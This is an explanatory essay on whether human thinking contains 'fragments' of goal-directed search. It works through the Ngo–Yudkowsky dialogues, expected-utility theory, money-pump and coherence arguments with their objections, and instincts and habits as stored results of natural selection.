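# Fragments of goal-directed search in human thought, and how they compare with a purely goal-directed agent

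## The claim that humans contain fragments of consequentialism

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a series of text chats about how hard it will be to build advanced AI systems that do what their makers intend. Yudkowsky used the word "consequentialism" to mean working out what the possible actions would lead to and taking the one that leads to a good outcome. In the second conversation, on 8 September, Ngo asked him to describe the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans and to explain how it came about. According to the transcript, published that November, Yudkowsky answered that humans contain "fragments of consequentialism", pieces whose interactions "partially imperfectly shadow" the real thing.

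He then made a stronger claim, that what people do "works" because of these structures, and "only insofar as they shadow consequentialism". This second claim is about what explains people's success, not just what is in their heads. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance by holding that people plan now and then but owe most of what they achieve to habit.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a human who gets food in two different environments. Because the result is the same despite different starting conditions, he concluded that the human must contain things that, whatever else they do, are "effectively searching" for motor signals (the nerve commands that move muscles) that lead to food.

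Much depends on what "effectively" means. A traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar city without speaking the language will usually have eaten by evening, and no stored rule about that city can explain it. But a person who eats from one fridge at home and another at work also gets food in two environments, and two routines would be enough for that. The example as Yudkowsky told it fits both people, so it shows that behaviour converges on an outcome but not what makes it converge.

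His answer to anyone who finds no tidy search procedure in the brain was that people who have met only the formal version of an idea tend to think only that version is real. He compared them to an inventor who thinks thermodynamics does not apply to his engine because it is not a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine. Every real engine obeys the laws that limit a Carnot engine, even though none is one. Later in the conversation he made a similar point with arithmetic. A person can reason about numbers through many steps and reach a conclusion that is still true of numbers, although nothing in the brain checks each step against all the numbers there are. Following a local rule at each step is enough. On this view, a fragment of consequentialism need not be a small copy of the ideal. The engine comparison assumes there is a law for minds as firm as the second law of thermodynamics, and whether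 the theorems about consistent choice supply one is a separate dispute.

Yudkowsky made this claim in one reply during a live chat. In a comment he added on 6 November, he asked readers not to summarise the dialogue as a statement of his main idea, since what he talks about depends on where the other person gets stuck. When Ngo's written summary called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble with, Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a" and said he had not spent much time on the subject until people started arguing about it. He also said more than once that he did not know which exercises would teach it. He did not list the fragments, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to break human decision-making into parts and check each one.

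### Consequentialism as a way of choosing

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" for a way of thinking, choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, rather than for the moral theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. A burglar who studies a street for a week and picks the house with the worst locks is a consequentialist in this cognitive sense. A convinced utilitarian who drives to the office on a Sunday out of habit is not one during the drive, despite believing the moral theory.

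Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, defines the cognitive sense this way: an agent does action X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. Yudkowsky's own description in the chat was a search for inputs which, when fed to a "result function" and then to a function that scores results, come out with a high score. Put together, the two descriptions give four steps:

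1. Predict what an action would lead to.
2. Rank the predicted outcomes.
3. Search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high.
4. Output the best action found.

If f(a) is the predicted result of action a, and s(r) is the score of result r, the agent outputs the action with the highest s(f(a)) among those it has considered. The agent's world model is whatever it uses to compute f. When predictions are uncertain, as they usually are, ranking the results is not enough, and the agent needs a utility function, a numerical scale that can also compare gambles. In practice the third step repeats the first two, since the agent proposes an action, predicts its result, scores it, and then proposes another.

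Arbital's own list has no separate step for search, and its example doesn't need one. In the example, an imagined machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible must choose whether to improve its own mind. It has only two options, so it can compare both without searching. A person with hundreds of muscles and a whole day ahead has more possible courses of action than any brain could list, so finding candidates worth scoring becomes a large part of the work. Backward chaining is one way to reduce that work. You start from the outcome, work out what would bring it about, then work out what would bring that about, until you reach something you can do now. If you want to be in Oxford, you need to be on a plane, so you go to the airport, whether or not you like airports.

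People can also plan such chains across unrelated subjects. In Arbital's example, someone makes a chess move to win a game, which wins a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. A chess program can't plan the later steps because it models only the board.

Instead of searching for actions that achieve a goal, a mind could in principle consist entirely of a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions. Ngo raised a version of this idea in his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September, when he suggested that acting on rules might be a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky replied that even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour, because the world between the action and the goal is complicated. He said a working rulebook would therefore need a physically unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe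 this, do that". Ngo agreed with the point about complexity.

The argument depends on how large the book must be. It is strong if an author has to write the book in advance for every case that could arise. It is weaker if the policy is built up by learning, since a learner only needs entries for the situations it meets, and weaker still if a rough rule covers many cases. How much of human life falls under those exceptions is an empirical question.

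### Three senses of goal-directed search

Saying that a system "searches for" a goal can mean any of three things. The first is as-if goal-directedness, which means only that the system's behaviour reaches the same outcome from many starting points, whatever produces that behaviour. The second is search in the past, in which an earlier process, such as natural selection or learning from reward, tried out rules and kept the one the system now follows because of what it had led to. The third is search at decision time, in which the system itself generates possible actions, predicts their outcomes and compares them before it acts.

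A spider can hang a web in a hedge or on a fence and catch flies in either place, so its behaviour is goal-directed in the as-if sense. There was also a search, which ran for millions of years as strands of DNA that built successful web-weavers left more copies than strands that did not. Arbital accepts as "a fair approximation" that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey, and this explanation doesn't require spiders to imagine the prey.

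When a rat learns a maze, the search takes place within its own lifetime. The rat tries various turns, becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to food, and eventually runs the turns that worked. It then acts as if it were pursuing a goal, but in a weaker sense than the spider does. If the rat has stored only a sequence of turns, it will reach the food from the place where it learned the maze but go wrong from anywhere else. Experiments would have to determine whether real rats store only that, but the imagined rat shows that as-if goal-directedness comes in degrees.

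A chess program that looks ahead through the game tree searches at decision time. It considers moves, works out the replies, scores the resulting positions and outputs a move. If a programmer wrote the scoring rule by hand, the program may depend little on any past search. It may also fail the as-if test. A program that looks two moves ahead with a poor scoring rule is searching for wins, but it will lose to any decent club player. For a very strong program, the as-if description becomes the most useful one, because an onlooker can predict that it will win more confidently than they can predict any particular move.

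The surest way to tell the three apart is to change the environment. Arbital's example is birth control. Natural selection did not respond at once when people began to use it, because human DNA reflects which genes spread in the ancestral environment. Likewise, the rat will run into a wall that was not there yesterday. The chess program can handle a position nobody has ever played because it works out each move afresh, but searching at decision time only helps it adapt to situations its world model covers. If somebody changes the rules of chess without updating the program, it will keep planning for the old game.

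Yudkowsky calls systems on the near side of that line pseudoconsequentialist. Such a system behaves in some ways as if it chose actions for the futures they lead to, but it has no explicit model and makes no explicit forecast. Besides natural selection, Arbital gives the example of a program that learns the video game Pong from reward. The program may have no representation of what would happen if it moved the paddle. It repeats policies that won last time, and they win again because Pong stays the same from one game to the next. The term therefore covers both searches and the products of searches. Natural selection is a search because it tries out variants and keeps some, though it has to wait for real results where a planner would use predicted ones. The trained Pong player is the product of a search, and once it has stopped learning, it no longer tries out variants.

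How much the "fragments" claim asserts depends on the sense of "goal-directed". Hardly anyone would deny that people act as if getting food were their goal, or that natural selection and learning shaped the rules behind this behavior. The claim that people get their food by comparing predicted outcomes before they act is about what happens in the brain in the seconds or hours beforehand, and it could be false of most meals. The following sections apply the same three questions to instinct, habit, simple decision rules and planning.

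### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's notion of search is broad. In earlier writing, he measured the power of an optimising process by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. Abram Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that this fails to distinguish two kinds of process.

A selection process, in Demski's terms, can try any option in the space, get a score for it and try another, and only the final answer counts. His example is simulated annealing, a computational method that proposes candidate solutions one after another and uses their scores to find better ones. A control process has only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers using sensors and fins, and each correction changes which corrections it can still make. If it misses, it cannot try again. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay on the same distinction, illustrates the contrast by imagining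 a device that could teleport you to any point in space and back, so that you could find the missile's target by visiting places until you found it.

Selection and control have to be measured differently. With selection, an observer can compare the output with an option drawn at random from the list. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to decide what else it could have done, and perhaps also which goal to score it against. The human who gets food is a controller in this sense, since there is no list of alternative days to compare theirs with. At one point in the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky used a person lying on the ground and twitching at random as the baseline. By that standard, nearly any organised behaviour counts as optimisation, including behaviour that runs entirely on stored rules.

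Demski described a series of systems ranging from inert to plainly agent-like. A bottle cap does its job without sensors or actuators. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it drifts. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat and can achieve a lot in a difficult environment, though it contains no representation of a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model but steer by formula, without search, though Demski was not sure about actual missiles. A system can therefore have a world model without planning. A chess program, at the agent-like end, is a controller because each move of a real game counts, but it chooses each move by running a selection process internally.

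Selection can also design a controller and then play no further part in what it does, as natural selection did with the spider. The two arrangements correspond to search at decision time and search in the past. As-if goal-directedness is how control looks to an observer who has not examined the mechanism. Demski did not claim to have a formal definition and ended by calling himself "somewhat confused". He thought the distinction between selection and control might sort kinds of analysis better than kinds of object. One reader commented that the distinction between searching internally and steering the outside world is more important, and that the first implies the second. Another replied that it does not, because a search that relies on a mistaken world model may achieve nothing in the world.

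Ngo raised Demski's distinction with Yudkowsky. He said that when he writes a poem line by line, he may look only a few words ahead and consider a couple of possibilities, yet the whole poem comes out highly optimised. He asked whether this counts as search, and whether a footballer dribbling a ball down the field does too. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips, and said that the danger comes from a search being strong, however it runs. He did not say whether either of Ngo's examples counts as search. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations, later gave his own reading, that for Yudkowsky the consequentialism "is in the plan, not the cognition".

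Counting every process that reliably achieves a goal as search may be the right level of description for Yudkowsky's purposes, which concerned powerful AI. It is too broad for explaining what goes on in people, because saying that humans succeed by searching then comes close to saying that they succeed by doing things that work. The poet and the footballer are hard cases only if search means generating and comparing options before acting, which is also the sense in which the claim can turn out wrong.

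### Evolution, learning and planning

Ngo proposed that biological agents have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky agreed on the ingredients but objected to the word "levels". In his account, evolution produced local rules because they promoted genetic fitness in the past. One such rule is to adjust behaviour after success or failure, as in operant conditioning, and another is to search through visualised plans. He saw no reason to treat one as a level above the other. When Ngo wrote up the conversation and called evolution "one source" of consequentialism, Yudkowsky changed the phrase to "the ultimate source". Ngo also suggested that people become more consequentialist by knowing about utility functions. Yudkowsky thought this effect was very slight, because humans reflect on their own minds so poorly.

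Yudkowsky did not claim that every part of the brain searches. Ngo raised the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns rather than searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed that it plausibly does little or no searching, but noted that no animal is only a visual cortex. He also said it is dangerous in general to look for consequentialism part by part, because someone could inspect every neuron that way and find none. He was still willing to say that other parts of a cat are more consequentialist than its visual cortex.

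*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that planning evolved late and took its ends from an older system. On this account, reinforcement learning came millions of years before any hominid could reason about distant consequences. When brains that could do so appeared, they used the new ability to get more of what the old reward signals already favoured, such as calories and sex. Ngo's order is therefore right as a sequence in time, even if the items are not levels with planning in command at the top. The essay cites no fossils or brain recordings. It argues from how natural selection works, by small additions to what already exists, which makes the story plausible but doesn't settle how much control planning has since acquired.

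### Two meanings of "shard"

The same essay contains the phrase "a thousand shards of desire", which readers easily confuse with the "fragments" of 2021. Yudkowsky asked why people do not simply care about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their own genes through themselves and their relatives. A creature that did would need no separate appetite. It would eat because it knew it had to eat to reproduce, and it would give up sweets once they stopped helping. He granted that such a creature is possible in principle. But natural selection cannot rewrite a whole design at once, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and the earliest brains could use only short-term signals. So brains came to reward things that had tended to go with reproduction, and people ended up with many separate desires, the "shards", for things such as sugar, fat,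 their children's welfare, status and music.

Those shards are ends, whereas the fragments described in 2021 are parts of the machinery people use to reach their ends. Either can vary without the other. A creature might pursue a single goal with patchy, half-automatic machinery. Another might have a thousand desires and trade them off against one another with flawless foresight, and it would still be a purely goal-directed agent with a complicated idea of what is good. The fact that humans have many desires is therefore not evidence that their planning is partial.

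In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner gave the word "shard" another meaning in their shard theory of human values. They use it for a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. Such a shard is closer to the fragments described in 2021 than to the desires described in 2007, because it takes part in making decisions. It comes from a person's experiences, though, and only indirectly from their genes.

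## What a purely goal-directed agent does

A purely goal-directed agent makes every choice with the same calculation. For each action it could take, it lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each one by the probability that the action would lead to it, and adds the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the action a that makes

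EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The probabilities come from the agent's world model and the utilities from its utility function.

A forager comes to a fork in a path. If it goes left, it finds berries worth 10 to it with probability 0.8, and otherwise nothing. If it goes right, it always finds nuts worth 6. Going left has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and going right has 6, so the forager goes left.

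Now suppose the planner eats the same kind of berry somewhere else and falls ill, so berries become worthless to it. The next time it reaches the fork, it values left at 0 and right still at 6. It goes right at once, whereas a forager acting from habit would go left again. The planner doesn't need another trip down the left path because it stores what lies at the end of each path separately from how much it wants what is there. It can also respond to a change in the odds. If it still likes berries as much as ever but sees birds stripping the bushes and lowers the chance of berries to 0.5, left is worth 5 and it goes right.

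With berries worth 10 and nuts worth 6, the forager prefers a chance of berries to certain nuts when the probability is above 0.6. Someone who watched it choose at many different probabilities could find that switching point from its choices alone, and could infer that nuts are worth six-tenths as much as berries. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling all the utilities or adding 5 to each would leave every choice the same.

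The fork is easy because it has two options and one step. With 30 options at each step, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead has 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences of actions to compare. If each action can turn out in two ways, there are almost 13 million paths. Looking 10 steps ahead, which is far fewer steps than a human day contains, gives about 590 trillion sequences even if each action has only one possible outcome. A machine that checked a million of them per second would need nearly 19 years.

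So no physical agent can do the whole calculation for a life in the open world. It has to ignore most options, look only a few steps ahead, or guess the value of positions it has not explored, and people do all of these when they plan. The purely goal-directed agent is an ideal, and the usual argument that real agents must resemble it is based on the consistency of their choices, not on how they think.

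### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
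- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z that is close enough to certain X beats Y, and some gamble close enough to certain Z loses to Y.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

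The theorem concerns an agent's preferences, not the process that produces them. An agent that looked up every choice in a huge table could satisfy all four conditions if the entries were consistent, without ever searching at decision time. Coherence is therefore closer to acting as if one had a goal than to planning. The theorem also gives no reason why a real agent should meet the conditions.

### Money pumps

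Philosophers have tried to supply that reason by showing that anyone who breaks the conditions can lose something for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because a small rise doesn't make up for the lower rank. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

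The academic pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap contract A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

This works only on someone who considers each offer without thinking about later ones. If the academic knew the whole scheme, he would see that taking B leads to paying for A, so he would take C and stop. Gustafsson answered with a version in which looking ahead does not help. The dean announces all the offers in advance. The academic can first pay to keep A, which ends the offers. If he refuses, he can have B. If he refuses B, he can have C, and if he refuses C, he keeps A for free.

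The academic decides by working backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. Refusing B at the offer before that would therefore leave him with C, so he would take B. So refusing to pay at the start would leave him with B. He prefers A to B even after a small payment, so he pays for a contract he could have kept for nothing. A longer series of such offers can cost him over a million dollars, as long as small losses of money don't change his preferences.

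The argument also works without a corrupt dean. Yair Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses a version with no trades, in which the person chooses once from all three options. Whatever he takes, he would rather have one of the others. An animal with preferences like these about three feeding sites could keep walking between them until it was exhausted, even with nobody exploiting it.

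These cases count against circular preferences, but the theorem requires more than avoiding those. A person might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C, which breaks transitivity without making a circle. Gustafsson argues for the theorem's conditions one by one. He claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

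### The comparison with thermodynamics

Yudkowsky's engine comparison depends on treating these arguments as laws that constrain any capable agent. A heat engine running between a hot source and a cold sink can turn at most a fraction 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of the heat it absorbs into work, with the temperatures in kelvin. If the source is at 600 kelvin and the sink at 300, the limit is one half for both a car engine and Carnot's ideal engine.

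In his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky complained about people who hear of a problem with expected-utility agents and propose an agent that optimises well but has no explicit utilities. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design.

Yudkowsky described utility more broadly in a later chat with Ngo. He said an agent has to weigh possible paths through time because the weights determine how much effort it puts into preparing for each. On this view, someone who packs an umbrella but no life jacket has used such weights without thinking of a number. Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. Yudkowsky replied that an observer could see honour as helping the agent find its way to some destination. When Ngo objected that people often don't see their own concepts like that, Yudkowsky called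 this a defect in their understanding of their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from that structure. To teach the idea, he suggested practising a few dozen times how to pump money from agents whose choices supposedly violate expected utility.

One weakness of the comparison is that utility can't be measured independently. Engineers can measure heat, work and temperature without assuming the second law, so they could detect an engine that broke it. But an observer has to infer an agent's utility from its choices, and what counts as a loss depends on what the observer thinks the agent wants. If the observer can attribute any wants to the agent, no choice could break the equivalent law for agents.

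### Shah's objection

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this problem precise in 2018. For any policy, one can define a utility function over whole histories, including the agent's own actions, that awards 1 point at each moment the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the highest possible score. One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, yet nobody would say that it pursues a goal.

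AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the same conclusion by considering an agent's observed behaviour. Whatever an agent has done, its utility function could rank that history above every other. Even the academic who lost $60 might have wanted above all to go through that sequence of swaps. So we can't tell whether a creature seeks food, money or anything else just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

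Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One way to restore a connection is to require that the utility function be simple compared with the behaviour it explains. A utility function for the forager needs only a few numbers, which an observer can use to predict its choices at forks the forager has never seen. A utility function for the twitching robot has to contain the whole rule for twitching, so it is no simpler than the rule and adds no information.

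Simplicity is a good test of a proposed goal, but it doesn't settle what a fallible creature wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Picking berries fits an agent that wants berries and plans perfectly, but it also fits one that wants to avoid berries and always chooses the worst action for that goal. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so an observer needs assumptions about values or mistakes that can't be inferred from the behaviour alone. This is less of a problem when testing only whether the purely goal-directed model fits, because that model assumes a perfect planner. But anyone who claims that people fit the model apart from their errors has the same problem again, because they have to say which choices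 are errors.

Another reply is to define the utility function only over outcomes, not over how they came about. If the academic cares only about his contract and his bank balance, paying $60 to end up where he began is only a loss. This restriction rules out the function that rewards every twitch for its own sake. But it is too strict for people, who may care about winning a race fairly or keeping a promise, not just about the medal or the money.

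Gustafsson's own rule falls between the two. He pointed out that if agents could draw unlimited distinctions between outcomes, such as between "A, minus the payment, when I could have kept A for free" and plain "A, minus the payment", any sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality. He proposed to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A kept promise and a broken one can then count as different. However, applying this rule requires deciding beforehand what it is rational to care about, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not settle that.

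Two further replies concern how agents come to have their preferences. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence constrains behaviour when combined with an agent's actual preferences and beliefs. An academic who already cares about rank and pay, and who notices that his preferences are circular, has a reason to drop one of them. He will then choose more like someone with a goal. The second reply is that natural selection and most kinds of training select behaviour by its results. An animal that values walking in circles for its own sake leaves fewer offspring than one that walks to food, so the bizarre utility functions in Shah's construction tend not to survive.

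I think these replies give good reasons to expect some goal-directedness in animals, but they depend on facts about what the agent wants or about the process that shaped it.

Those facts do not follow from the theorem alone. Selection for results could produce a well-adapted rule as easily as a planner, so the argument from selection supports the claim that an agent will act as if it had goals more than the claim that it will search when it makes a decision.

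### Thornley's objection

Shah accepted for the sake of argument that capable agents will look coherent, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect maximising expected utility with avoiding bad strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

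Thornley mainly challenged completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap has no utility function in the theorem's sense.

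A trader can try to exploit the gap. He offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back, minus a dollar, for the album. The agent has no preference for or against either swap, so it may accept both and end up a dollar worse off, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggested that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it then refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

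Thornley argued that the policy never forces the agent to take the worse of two options, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can plan for them. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if at least one outcome there is no worse than what it is giving up, so the policy always allows at least one option. A forbidden option is also never better than a permitted one. The forbidden option is worse than something the agent gave up, so if the permitted option were worse still, then by transitivity it would also be worse than what the agent gave up, and the policy would have forbidden it too.

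Defenders of completeness can reply that the agent has in effect changed its preferences, since from now on it will always pick the album over the egg minus a dollar. But an agent that had never owned the egg might pick either, so the choice depends on the agent's past. No utility function over outcomes alone can represent that dependence. A function over whole histories could, but Shah showed that such a function can represent any behavior. Restricting utility to outcomes avoids Shah's objection but leaves Thornley's agent as a counterexample.

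Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options it has already passed up. This principle rules the policy out. He also argues that agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan face other problems. Thornley replies that even if rationality requires an ideal agent to ignore the past, a real one may follow the policy, lose nothing by it and never come under pressure to change.

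Yudkowsky's comparison with the second law of thermodynamics therefore supports only a weaker law. Circular preferences leave an agent that cares about outcomes worse off. An agent with gaps in its preferences may avoid this harm if it remembers what it turned down. A person who can't rank a career against a friendship may be in the same position, and so be no worse at getting what they want.

### Predictions that experiments can check

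Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. But from a success like Apollo alone, we can't tell whether it came from search at decision time or from well-trained rules. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs situations where the two lead to different behaviour, and must define beforehand what counts as an outcome, so that nobody can invent a utility function afterwards to fit the results.

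The forager's illness is one such situation. If berries lose their value while the creature is somewhere else, a planner should avoid the left path on its next visit. The experimenter has to look at that first choice, because after one disappointing trip a creature that learns only from reward will start to shift away from that path too. The prediction also assumes that the creature knows which path leads to berries. Otherwise it may plan well and still go the wrong way.

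Another test is to block a path. When one route to a goal is blocked, the next-best route is often a very similar one that is still open, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If a tree falls across the left path, the forager should take a detour through the undergrowth if the berries are still worth more than the nuts, even though that route has never brought it any food. If the detour reduces utility by 1 unit, the berries are worth 8 − 1 = 7 and the forager should take it. If it reduces utility by 3, the berries are worth 5 and the forager should go right, because persisting towards them would not maximise expected utility.

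The model also predicts trade-offs. Suppose the forager is indifferent between nuts for certain and a 0.6 chance of berries, and between nuts for certain and a 0.75 chance of a root. If nuts are worth 6, berries must be worth 10 and the root 8. The forager should then be indifferent between the root for certain and a 0.8 chance of berries, even if it has never faced that choice. Its hunger has to stay the same throughout, since a change in what it wants would change the numbers. People's choices can be tested the same way. Consistent answers would show that one utility function describes their choices, but a set of well-tuned rules could produce the same answers without any planning.

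## Instincts and habits as stored results of past outcomes

An instinct is a behavioural rule set mainly by genes, and it spread because ancestors who had it left more offspring. A habit is a learned response that an animal repeats because it was rewarded in the past. Neither requires the animal to predict anything when it acts, which raises the question of how much human success comes from searching for good outcomes.

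### Natural selection as a search that stores its results

Suppose half the animals in a population inherit a rule, such as freezing when a shadow passes overhead, and the other half don't. Carriers of the rule leave 3 offspring each on average, the others leave 2, and the young take after their parents. Out of every 100 animals, the 50 carriers leave 150 offspring and the other 50 leave 100. Carriers are then 150 out of 250, so their share has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. In general, if p is the share of carriers, w₁ the average number of offspring a carrier leaves and w₂ the number anyone else leaves, the share in the next generation is

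p′ = p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂)

The share of animals with the rule rises to 0.69 after the second generation and to about 0.98 after ten. The rule spreads because hawks catch more of the animals that keep moving, without any animal predicting anything. This search stores its results in the survivors' genes.

Genes store the rule without the reason for it. A descendant that freezes under a shadow has no record of the hawks. If the hawks die out and freezing only wastes feeding time, carriers may leave 2 offspring each while the others leave 3. The carriers' share would then take another ten generations to fall back to one half. Until then, most of the population would keep freezing at the shadows of harmless birds.

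### Adaptation-executers

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. They reasoned that natural selection can't tailor one organism's behaviour to a particular situation and can only spread rules that did well on average. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes both the claim and the reasoning.

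Yudkowsky took up the slogan in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) and illustrated it with people's liking for sugar and fat, which persists even though the scarcity that made it useful has ended. If taste worked by calculating what would help a person reproduce, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

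A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry. Yudkowsky pointed out that it doesn't get anyone food. In this case the instinct works by supplying a reward, which makes a person want more of what they have just eaten. If that was chocolate, the person then learns where to find it and may plan to buy some.

Contraception is the usual test of whether people maximise fitness. A person whose only goal was to spread their genes might use it to space out births, since two well-fed children can leave more descendants than five hungry ones. But they wouldn't use it to stay childless, unless they put the effort they saved into raising their relatives' children. Many people do use it to stay childless, so people do not in general maximise fitness.

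Contraception shows that people's goals differ from the results that shaped those goals, but not that people lack goals or fail to plan for them. Someone who takes a pill every morning to avoid being pregnant next year is choosing an action for its predicted outcome.

### Sotala's objection

Kaj Sotala objects that fitness was never the target of selection. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding peppered moths for a light colour. A hundred moths carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light colour and 80 copies of a variant for dark colour. He breeds only the moths that look light enough to him, and they pass on 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark one. That comes to 45 copies for each original copy of the light variant and 32.5 for each original copy of the dark one.

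Those two numbers are the variants' fitness, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths. It would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness, because whatever he bred for would by definition have the highest fitness. Sotala argued that the arithmetic is the same when birds do the choosing. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common because birds had more trouble seeing them, and when the air cleared, light moths took over again. On his view, selection favoured dark colouring and then light colouring.

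Some bacteria go through such reversals repeatedly. A strain that makes a toxin and its antidote can kill off its rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that have dropped it do better. The antidote then becomes useless too and disappears, which leaves the population vulnerable to the next strain that makes both.

Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water. But once every bush has become a tree, they all spend energy on trunks and bear less fruit than the bushes did. In the example of the freezing animals, average fitness rises from 2.5 offspring to 2.6 in one generation only because a carrier's success doesn't depend on how many other carriers there are.

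Sotala also denied that contraception broke an old link between sex and children. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, two field researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Farmers, who can put children to work, tend to have larger families. He concluded that selection gave people separate desires for sex, having children and looking after them, and made them weigh these against other wants according to their circumstances. In a 2022 survey he cited, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

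A commenter replied that the breeder's preference for light moths is arbitrary and determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild the colour that spreads depends on which moths survive better. Dark moths spread for that reason, and later light ones did. The commenter has the better argument, because we can predict which colour will spread in the next city from what helps moths survive there, but not by assuming that selection favours dark moths.

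Sotala replied that he accepted that a behaviour, once it exists, continues whether or not it still has the effect that created it. He rejected the stronger claim that what people do today no longer has anything to do with what selection favoured. Calling instincts stored results requires only the first claim. He and the commenter agree that animals inherit traits and desires, not a calculation of fitness.

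### The goose and the wasp

The standard example of an instinct is the way a greylag goose retrieves an egg, which Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described in 1938. According to *Konrad Lorenz*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, a goose that sees an egg outside her nest does a double take, then stretches her neck over the egg and rolls it home with the underside of her bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway, she keeps drawing her head back to the nest as though the egg were still there.

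The title of their paper, *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), names two components. The taxis is a movement that a stimulus steers, here the small sideways corrections that keep the egg from rolling off. The instinctive behaviour pattern is the pull towards the nest. When the egg is gone, the corrections stop, but the goose still completes the pull. If she were pulling because she expected the egg to end up in the nest, she would have no reason to continue.

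*Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, offers another explanation by modeling the goose as a control system, like a thermostat. The simulated goose also keeps moving when the thing it is tracking suddenly vanishes, so a real goose's pulling at nothing doesn't prove that it runs a fixed sequence of movements. Under both explanations, the goose acts without comparing possible outcomes, since a thermostat doesn't forecast anything either.

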